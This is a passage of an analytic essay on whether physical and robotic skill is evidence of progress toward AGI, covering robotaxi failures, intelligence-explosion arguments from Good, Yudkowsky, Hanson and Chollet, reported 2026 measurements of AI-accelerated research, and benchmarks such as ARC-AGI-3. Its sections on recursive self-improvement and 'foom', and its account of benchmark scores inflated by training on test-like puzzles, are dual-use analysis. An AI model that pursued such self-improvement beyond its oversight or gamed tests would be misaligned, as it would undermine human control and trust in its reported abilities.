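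The construction zones are more informative because the failures came back. A single entry could have been bad luck, or a sensor blinded by a flashing light. After the June recall, the engineers knew about the problem and had good reason to fix it. A system that understood closures should have handled most new ones after training on a few dozen examples, whereas a patch would cover only closures like those that prompted it. Even so, the ratio of 0.43 is moderate because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly between July and November, or how often people drive into closed lanes. If the cars handled thousands properly, 11 mistakes would suggest insufficient reliability more than a lack of understanding.

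Unlike the participants in the 2012 exchange, the essayist of 2023 said in advance how particular observations would affect an estimate of how near AGI is. Robotaxis that still struggled with rare situations in 2030 would lower the estimate. If they had spread across the United States but remained rare elsewhere, it would stay the same. Cars that could quickly learn to drive in new countries, with unfamiliar signs and rules, would raise it a lot. The essayist saw a 75% chance that a tourist would still drive better than a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city in 2030. So far the record fits the first two descriptions best. Waymo operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, as Potter reports, but has just had to stop using freeways because of rare situations. The essayist's critic had expected robotaxis in 10 to 20 American cities by the middle of 2023, a forecast that came true about three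 years late.

All this changes the probability of AGI in the next ten years only slightly. The ban would be about as likely whether or not language models were going to become AGI by 2036, because the cars that drove into the construction zones run on software developed for driving. Their mistakes are relevant to the modules argument, since even an excellent driving module seems to lack the ordinary understanding of people and roadworks that would be useful elsewhere. But they can't show that a general model would make the same mistakes. If AGI has to include driving, as Brooks assumed, a general model would have to be tested by letting it drive a car, with enough computing power on board to react in time, on a road where the lanes have changed overnight.

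## Whether rapid self-improvement depends on skill in the physical world

An AI system that could not keep a car in its lane might still be very good at designing AI. This matters because much of the worry about AGI arriving suddenly concerns rapid self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the loop depends on machines that see and move well, clumsy robots are a reason to expect plenty of warning, but otherwise it could start while robots still can't load a washing machine.

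### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
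4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

The argument relies only on the ability to design machines, although the definition also covers diagnosing diseases and writing novels. To start the same loop, a machine would have to surpass people at designing AI, but not at anything else. Driving and catching balls probably fall outside the definition, since few people would call them intellectual activities.

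Good's four steps don't say how large each improvement will be. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the key issue and describes it as a matter of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), means how much a system gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a system's ability to design AI, and each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. After n redesigns the total gain is

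10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

If r is 0.5, the gains shrink and their total never passes 20 points. If r is 1, each redesign adds 10 points. If r is 1.2, the tenth redesign adds about 52 points, and the gains keep growing until the system runs short of something like chips or ideas.

Getting better at driving doesn't start this series unless it also makes the system better at designing AI. A car that has learned to brake earlier is no closer to inventing a new learning algorithm. Practice at Atari games changed DQN's estimates of what each move was worth, but not the rule for correcting those estimates, which DeepMind's programmers had written. Research on games and robots has often given people ideas for better AI, but in those cases people do the designing, so AI improves only as fast as they can work.

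### Rewarding an agent for designing agents

In "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues hypothesize that a simple reward can produce broad intelligence. They argue that reward is enough for perception, language, social intelligence and several other abilities. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, points out that their list leaves out the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. People have that ability, so an AGI should have it too. If reinforcement learning leads directly to AGI, there should be some environment in which an agent can learn to design other agents.

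Alexander is careful to separate designing from learning. An agent that updates its own behavior from experience has not designed a new agent, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a human being. To design an agent, it has to write one down as computer code. Alexander describes an environment that would reward this:

1. The environment picks a random number k and shows it to the agent.
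2. The agent has exactly k keystrokes in which to write the code for a child agent, along with a mathematical proof that the code really is an agent.
3. A function f measures how good the child is.
4. The parent receives that measurement as its reward, or −1 if it failed to produce a valid child. Then the next round begins.

The fixed number of keystrokes stops a parent from scoring higher by writing many trivial children instead of one good one. Suppose a trivial child takes 10 keystrokes and earns 1 point, while a better one takes 100 and earns 2. Without the rule, a parent could type the trivial child ten times in the time it takes to type the better one, and earn 10 points instead of 2. The proof is necessary because no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether it is an agent.

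Choosing f is the hard part, because the best-known measure of an agent's general ability is impossible to compute, and it isn't clear that the approximations measure what Silver and Sutton had in mind. Alexander suggests trying some of the approximations with existing agents such as DQN, but doubts that the children would be impressive.

Everything in this environment is text, so an agent could succeed in it without a camera or a body, and Chalmers's thinker/talker would be at no disadvantage. It is less clear that an agent in the physical world would ever learn to design agents as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Alexander doubts that anyone could be sure it would, because a clever agent may find a way to reach its goal without that step. For example, a delivery robot that keeps slipping in a puddle could in principle write itself a better control program, but walking around the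 puddle is much easier.

Programming tasks that a computer can score have since made the idea more practical. If a developer asks an agent to write code that trains a small model, and rewards the agent based on how well that model does on a test, the agent is in a rough version of Alexander's environment. The test is a narrow substitute for f, but engineers can run it.

Alexander also considers the objection that reinforcement learning could lead to AGI just by helping people build it, perhaps by producing a better computer chip. He replies that this would be an indirect route, and that nobody credits the inventor of the sail with discovering America. This is a fair reply to "Reward is enough", but it matters less to someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive, because AGI may still depend on indirect help. For example, a robot with no talent for design could bring AGI closer by installing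 servers.

### A general learner on GitHub

Some people have thought that a crude general learner already exists and that only engineering work remains. In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter claimed to be able to download "an inefficient but functional subhuman AGI" from the code-sharing site GitHub, and said that making it superhuman would only require adding a planet's worth of computing power.

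The system was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers far too many possibilities for any computer to run. MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's perfect predictions with a simpler statistical method, tries out many random sequences of actions in its predicted world, and picks the action that seems to lead to the most reward. It learned to play Pac-Man and a few other simple games this way.

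Another commenter, who had programmed a version of it, suspected that even a planet's worth of computing power would not be enough. The predictor relied mostly on the latest observations, so it tended to miss connections between events far apart. The planner tried to consider every possible action at least once, which is hopeless when there are millions. The commenter still regarded both as technical problems that some academic might solve.

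A skeptic replied that resurrecting the dead must then be a matter of engineering too, because a program could go through every possible brain until it reached the right ones, and anybody could post that program on GitHub. The defenders reasonably answered that AIXI turns the vague problem of intelligence into one of predicting sequences, where researchers can measure progress. That answer looks better now than in 2014, because language models learn by predicting sequences of text, though nobody built them by running MC-AIXI on a bigger computer.

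As an argument about self-improvement, the claim doesn't specify who will do the engineering. MC-AIXI's skill at Pac-Man is irrelevant if people do it, and if MC-AIXI has to do it, it must be good at designing predictors, which Pac-Man doesn't test. MC-AIXI would be especially poorly suited to this work because, as one participant noted, AIXI cannot conceive of its own existence, and an agent that cannot recognize that it is a program will have trouble planning to rewrite itself. Someone who considered giving MC-AIXI free access to a real computer predicted that "not much will happen".

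### Three days of Go

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search explored where they led, and training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had found best. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human player.

AlphaGo Zero's success revived an old argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI system could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky gave his side in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). As he recalled, Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge accumulated in each field and on specialized components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought the basic design of the learner mattered more. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go,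 used a simpler design than its predecessor, and played better. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them. This happened without any self-improvement, so Yudkowsky concluded that rapid gains don't require it.

Hanson replied that the debate was about systems with abilities as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Broad systems such as the human brain seem complicated, and most software solves problems through complex combinations of simple tools. Hanson would therefore look at how complex the broadest AI systems are. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

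One reader fairly objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. If every field needs a mass of special components, a program with so little built-in knowledge of Go is less likely to succeed. Its success is therefore evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only weak evidence, because Go has exact rules and a computer can simulate it perfectly. Language models are much stronger evidence by Hanson's own standard, since they are broad and their basic design is fairly simple. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued. But he also saw that this made Good's loop less central, because if developers can reach human-level AI just by using more computing power, such systems might exist for some time before any explosion.

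Neither man cared much about skill at Go itself. They would hardly have discussed the game if DeepMind had spent ten years programming in expert knowledge. A reader of the exchange suggested a more relevant test, in which researchers would work hard on networks that output changes to their own weights and architecture. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these networks would do some of their own design. If performance did not improve much, the reader would take this as evidence against foom.

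### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" makes the most direct case for the importance of senses and bodies. Chollet argued that intelligence is tied to particular senses and movements, a particular environment and upbringing, and a particular problem. He imagined a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, so it might not survive more than a few days. Chollet concluded that the mind has to develop together with its body and environment, and that improving the brain alone cannot make an agent arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot make a factory arbitrarily productive.

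If Chollet is right, a system that improves its own software will soon need richer experience of the world, and slow progress in robotics would be a good reason to expect slow progress overall. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Part of the dispute is mathematical. Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, and cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random selection from all possible worlds. It has patterns, and some learners can pick up many more of them than others. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails

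P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule starts at 50%. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed predictor is correct from the start, but Laplace's rule is nearly as good after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule soon approaches 7%, while the fixed predictor never improves. Laplace's rule is therefore more general, although, unlike a person, it will never detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails.

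Laplace's rule requires data from some coin flips, and Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but it doesn't follow that a learner needs a lot. He asks what difference it would make if an AI took three days to get used to an octopus's body. People have learned to drive cars and fly planes, though evolution didn't prepare them for either.

The reply's logic is right, but it relies too readily on the example of AlphaGo Zero learning Go in three days. AlphaGo Zero learned that fast because it had a perfect simulation of the game, and nobody has one of an octopus's arms, let alone of a factory. Chollet also argues, with good reason, that when one part of a system improves quickly, the other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but still have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might be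 only 50 times as fast.

An AI that designs AI needs an environment to learn from, as Chollet says, but that environment is mostly a data center. A researcher with an idea for a better training method writes the code, trains a model and looks at the scores. This can take weeks and cost a lot of money, so the need for experience limits how fast the research goes. But the researcher doesn't need a camera or a robot's hand to get that experience.

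### Practice and self-improvement

Developers sometimes describe a system as improving itself when it is practicing. SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, use the phrase "open-ended self-improvement" for a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games. SIMA 2 sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its developers made it by training a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, mainly on recordings of people playing. After that, it can practice without human demonstrations:

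1. A Gemini model watches the game and sets a task that the agent can probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success.
4. Training on the scored attempts adjusts SIMA 2's weights.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that SIMA 2 had never trained on, and reports that the agent learned new skills there. The agent needed no score from the game, because Gemini can judge a video of almost any task. This is an advance on DQN, which could learn only in games that awarded points.

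The loop changes only the agent's weights, which is the kind of improvement Alexander compares to reading a book. The training method and the scoring instructions, which the team had adjusted to match people's preferences, stay the same. When SIMA 2 gets better at gathering wood, the model that scores it does not get better at scoring, and the next agent will not learn any faster.

SIMA Team also measured how learning to act affected the agent's other abilities. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The team calls these losses minor, and they are small compared with what other researchers have seen in models trained only on actions, which lost the ability to converse entirely. But programming and mathematics are the skills an AI designer needs most, so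 the training made the agent less suited to improving itself.

The same study tested Gemini models that had not been trained on the games. The small one succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, even after the team had worked hard on the instructions. The team concluded that skill at acting does not emerge from training on language and images. GPT-6 Astra's success with robot arms in 2026 makes that conclusion look too strong, but the result does show that a model in 2025 could write working programs and still fail at nearly every task in a video game.

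Physical Intelligence used a similar loop on real robots with its model π*0.6, also from 2025. The robot attempts a job such as making espresso or folding laundry, and a person sometimes takes over by remote control to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the job will take. If a movement leaves the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted, software labels it as good. The robot's model trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and afterward the operator asks it for good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

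Those are large gains for a café or a laundry, but making twice as much espresso doesn't make a robot any better at inventing ways to train robots. The company's engineers invented the labels and will also have to invent whatever replaces them.

Practice can lead to self-improvement if the system practices designing AI. For example, an agent could learn by trial and error to write better training code, and that code may help its successor learn faster.

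### Three loops

A better AI design is of little use without computers to run it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organization Forethought distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. The loops involve very different physical work.

| Loop | What AI improves | Physical work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the programs that run models | Very little beyond keeping existing data centers running |
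| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Laboratory experiments and trial manufacturing |
| Chip production | The number of chips in the world | Building factories and power plants, and supplying them with materials |

The loops also run at different speeds. A developer can start using a better training method as soon as it works, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured first, and a new factory takes years to build.

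Even a small amount of physical work can slow a loop down a lot. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. The whole process then runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would run only five times as fast. In the software loop, the remaining 20% might be time spent waiting for training runs to finish, which better robots would not shorten. In chip technology, technicians might spend that time preparing and testing samples, and good robots would help a great deal with this work.

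Technicians in a chip factory can do the physical work by following an AI's instructions, so the chip technology loop could begin while robots are still clumsy. The production loop could also begin with human workers, but it would soon run short of construction workers and electricians. It therefore has the greatest need for machines with physical skill.

Alex Gajewski of Pantograph told *The Economist*, in the article that the Hindustan Times carried, that a robot capable of assembling copies of itself will exist in less than two years. If each robot could assemble another in a month, 1,000 robots would become about four million within a year. But assembly is only the last stage of production, so somebody would also have to supply four million sets of motors, batteries and chips. Copying would also increase the number of robots without improving them. Chollet observed in 2017 that robots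 were already helping to make better robots, and that the process had not exploded.

The same article gives reasons to doubt the date. Making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the task hundreds of times a day for years, and wires that bend repeatedly eventually break. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. But the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, so a robot that could do useful factory work might spread quickly.

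### What AI companies measured in 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum user who discussed AlphaStar also doubted that AI could speed up AI research before AGI exists. The user argued that AI research has no equivalent of the human games AlphaStar imitated or its quick, automatically scored practice matches, and that automating that research may be as hard as building AGI. Another user replied that a superhuman AI programmer would still be fairly narrow but would speed up research.

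Some evidence on this came in November 2026, when METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR divided the speed-up among its causes.

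In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

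Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organization. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

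These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the companies measured different things. An agent can finish half of the short tasks while the long ones still determine when the next model is ready. That would explain both OpenAI's figures and Google's steady index. Anthropic may also have got more out of its models. The evidence favors the user who thought AI could speed up research before AGI exists. It doesn't show an explosion, since one doubling of the pace is little evidence about r. To estimate r, METR would have to measure whether the faster pace leads to another increase and how large it is.

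The work these companies measured consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, none of which requires a robot. In the month when METR published its estimate, three Claude models failed to put away any laundry in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, so skill with a robot's hands does not explain why research at Anthropic was speeding up.

Physical clumsiness is therefore poor evidence that the software loop is far off. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to AI research speeding up sharply within two years. They might think robots have a 75% chance of still failing at laundry next summer if the speed-up is coming, and an 85% chance if it isn't. Seeing the robots fail would lower their estimate only to about 27%. Now suppose OpenAI's agents are finishing 80% of those research tasks by next summer, and that this is twice as likely if the speed-up is coming as if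 it isn't. That observation would raise the estimate from 30% to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to choose plausible ones that make laundry more informative than the research tasks.

Sensory skill is slightly relevant to the software loop. When a model such as GPT-6 Astra can steer a robot arm without special training, that is a sign of broad ability, which probably helps with research too. Improvement that comes from weeks of practice on one factory job is not such a sign. For the production loop, though, even narrow skill is an important sign. Robots that could work full shifts building chip factories would remove one of that loop's main limits, even if each could do only one job and none could write code.

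## Tests that would separate general progress from narrow skill

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of AI, has released a free program that gets a perfect score on 25 video games by repeating the moves of people who solved them. The program would be useless on any other game. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation explains that it released the program to show that a score on published games does not measure progress toward AGI.

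Training data can also inflate a score, more subtly than replaying moves does. In the Foundation's older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The Foundation kept the puzzles it used for official scores secret, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, little in the secret puzzles is new to the model. The Foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched green to the number 3 and magenta to 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

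Robot scores are ambiguous in the same way. To interpret one, a tester has to know what the system started with and how much practice it had.

### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, who co-founded the Foundation, wants to measure learning instead of skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test differed from the practice. As a formula:

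I = Avg over tasks T [ ω · θ · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task within some chosen scope. Chollet would use tasks that matter to people.
- θ is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved, and ω is the value people place on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p_C is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.
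- GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that a system would still have to work out if it had only its starting knowledge and the simplest program that is perfect in practice.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before it practiced.
- E is experience, the new and relevant information that practice offered, measured against the size of the solution.

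The last three depend on H(s), the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s|r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it can use r for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task, Train the shortest program that is perfect in the practice situations, and Start the system before any practice. Then

GD = H(Sol | Train, Start) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] / H(Sol)

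E = Σ_t [H(Sol | System_t) − H(Sol | System_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

where System_t is the system at step t of its practice and data_t is what it observes at that step.

Chollet explains generalization difficulty with labeled points on a line. In training, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". Roughly the shortest rule that fits is "true above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right, but it is longer. In a task with high generalization difficulty, the simplest rules that fit the training examples are not enough for the test.

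Only relevant knowledge counts as priors, so a language model that learns to set a table loses almost no credit for also knowing French history. Experience counts only when it contains useful information the system hasn't yet absorbed, so it can't be measured by hours alone. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, all 100 steps count against the slow one.

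No program can calculate H for every string, so nobody can compute a real robot's score. The formula is most useful as a list of what a test has to control.

### Three robots setting a table

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two robots can both set a table in unfamiliar kitchens 90% of the time. Each starts with a fifth of the solution, and each practice attempt offers on average another 0.4% of it. Robot A practiced 5,000 times in dozens of kitchens, which together resembled most of what it met in the test. Robot B practiced 250 times in a single kitchen. A third robot, C, also reaches 90% after only 25 attempts, but its engineers had built in nearly everything it needed. Let ω be 1, and assume that all three robots always reach the required skill.

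| Robot | Attempts | GD | P | E | 0.9 × GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.009 |
| B | 250 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.043 |

Robot B scores about 50 times as high as A, because A needed more experience and its varied practice left less for it to work out in the test. C appears to learn the fastest of the three, but its score is less than a tenth of B's.

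C is hard to tell apart from B in current robotics. Google DeepMind's small robot model adapts to new robots with little practice, but only after training on a large amount of earlier robot data. Whether it is more like B or C depends on how much of that data was relevant, which outsiders can't check.

Chollet doesn't insist that skill-acquisition efficiency is the only correct definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Both points seem right. A system that already contained the solution to almost every human task would score badly on Chollet's formula but still meet most definitions of AGI. Efficient learning matters because it is the best available evidence of how a system would handle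 tasks nobody has prepared it for.

Chollet considers inborn reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, too specific to be of interest unless the goal is to build an artificial human body, but Brooks would have said that setting them aside leaves out the hard part.

### Tests from the animal laboratory

Psychologists who study animals have long needed to separate understanding from habit, and have designed many experiments to do so. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated laboratory for running such experiments on AI systems. A 2023 paper with the same main title, by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, describes an improved version. The agent appears as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig in a walled arena with realistic physics. It sees what is in front of it, can move and turn, and earns rewards by touching objects that stand for food.

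The main set of tests has 900 tasks in ten levels. In the lowest level, food lies in the open. In higher levels, food rolls behind a wall just as the lights go out, or the agent has to choose the larger of two quantities. In a task borrowed from research on tool use, food lies between two blocks, and pushing the wrong block knocks the food into a forbidden zone. One level repeats earlier tasks with the walls and floor in different colors, which should not affect an agent that has understood the tasks.

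These experiments can identify which ability an agent is missing. An agent that finds food in mazes but stops searching when the food goes out of sight lacks object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist. A driving score could not isolate this problem, although the Waymo that lost sight of a police officer directing traffic may have had a related one.

The organizers of a 2019 competition gave entrants the arena but kept the 900 tasks secret, so nobody could practice on them. A later study by some of the same researchers compared 30 of the entries with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children did better on most of the tests. The programs did about as well as the children at simple navigation but much worse when they had to take a detour or remember a hidden object, and both groups were poor at using tools. In 2024 another group tested language models in the arena without training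 them for it. The models could do some of the tasks, but children still did better. Both comparisons predate the models that learned to steer robots in 2026.

The 900 tasks are no longer secret, and the project has published more than 12,000 further tasks on object permanence alone. An agent trained on these tasks could get a high score without having the general ability, whereas a rat that solves a maze on its first visit to the laboratory has had no such training.

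Success at an easy task is also poor evidence of learning if a few handwritten rules can match a powerful learner at it. Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, a learning agent with 200 million weights, for a million steps to collect food in the open arena. They also wrote a simple program by hand that heads for food and turns at random when it gets stuck. Over 100 trials, they found no significant difference between the two.

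### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to Chollet's formula. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, guess the goal and work out how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games wait for each move because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes.

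The designers tried to control every quantity in the formula's fraction. To limit the effect of priors, they used no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Players need only what Chollet thinks people are born knowing, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. To make generalization difficult, the designers made the secret games unlike the public ones. They also rejected games that were too similar to each other, which they defined as two games that a single program could solve while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is a practical version of the comparisons Chollet makes with H. They measured experience by counting moves.

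On each level, an AI system scores

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of moves it took and h is the median for the people who completed the level. If people need 10 moves and the system needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. There is a limit on the extra credit for beating people, and later levels count for more.

The Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it solved it completely. So every game is solvable, but a typical person would not solve them all, and the baseline leaves out people who got stuck.

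At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Keeping its reasoning |
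|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The last column uses software from the model's developer, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

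Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores owe more to heavy prompt optimization than to general intelligence. That describes this software poorly, because it contains no strategy for the games. The human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the last column is probably the fairer comparison with people. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer and objects only to software built for the test.

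Purpose-built software can raise a score. The Foundation hired researchers to write software around three of the public games and then tried it on the others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Purpose-built systems can also score well on secret games, as the Foundation's own competition shows. Its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system entered specifically for that contest, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard set-up, though on a different set of games.

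Training can have the same effect without any visible software. Opus 5 was released after the format of the games became public. The Decoder reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private test with similar puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Training on puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would explain these results, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

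GPT-6 Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same suspicion applies. But its result is hard to dismiss, because it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Leading models usually need about as few moves as people once they understand a game, though the Foundation had expected them to keep needing many more. Astra could also control robot arms it had no special training for, which practice at puzzle games would hardly explain.

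Counting moves doesn't show how much money a system uses, however. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the Foundation paid people less than $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that mastering them would not prove that a system is AGI, so it didn't change its standard when Astra mastered them. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

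GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on these games but failed at the laundry, so mastering them also doesn't carry over to physical work.

### Turing tests with a body

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Harnad objected that writing is only part of what people do. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can also deal with objects and other people in a way nobody could tell apart from a human's, for a lifetime if necessary. He suspected that a machine would need much of this physical ability even to pass the written test, because otherwise its words would not be connected to the things they refer to. Language models have made this less plausible, since they write fluently about places without any sensory access to them.

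Harnad's test would be extremely hard to pass by narrow engineering, because the judge could ask for anything a person can do. But it is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a robot with a general learning method has a 1% chance of passing today, because its hands and batteries are poor, and a narrow robot has a one-in-a-million chance. Passing would raise the odds that a robot's method is general by a factor of 10,000, while failing would lower them by only about 1%. Researchers could therefore watch robots fail for another thirty years and learn little about whether their methods are general.

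An easier version, the embodied Turing test, starts with animals. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues, including LeCun, proposed it in 2023. A tester compares an artificial animal with a living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Zador's group wants to shift attention from language and games to abilities that people share with other animals.

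This test can measure gradual progress because there are many animals, some much simpler than others. It is also easier to cheat. Engineers could train a robot beaver in millions of simulated streams, and it might build excellent dams and do nothing else. The tester would have to break the dam in an unusual place, or replace the branches with stones, and compare the robot's response with a beaver's. Even a robot that passed every variation would have shown only that it is as adaptable as a beaver. Tests on beavers can't settle whether human intelligence can be reached from there, which is the part of Brooks's argument still in dispute.

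### Coffee and the five levels

Wozniak's test, making coffee in an unfamiliar home, is much cheaper to run, but developers know the task in advance. A company could record thousands of kitchens, train a robot on every common coffee maker and pass the test even if the robot couldn't make toast. Success would be good evidence that the robot can find its way around unfamiliar kitchens, but only weak evidence of other abilities.

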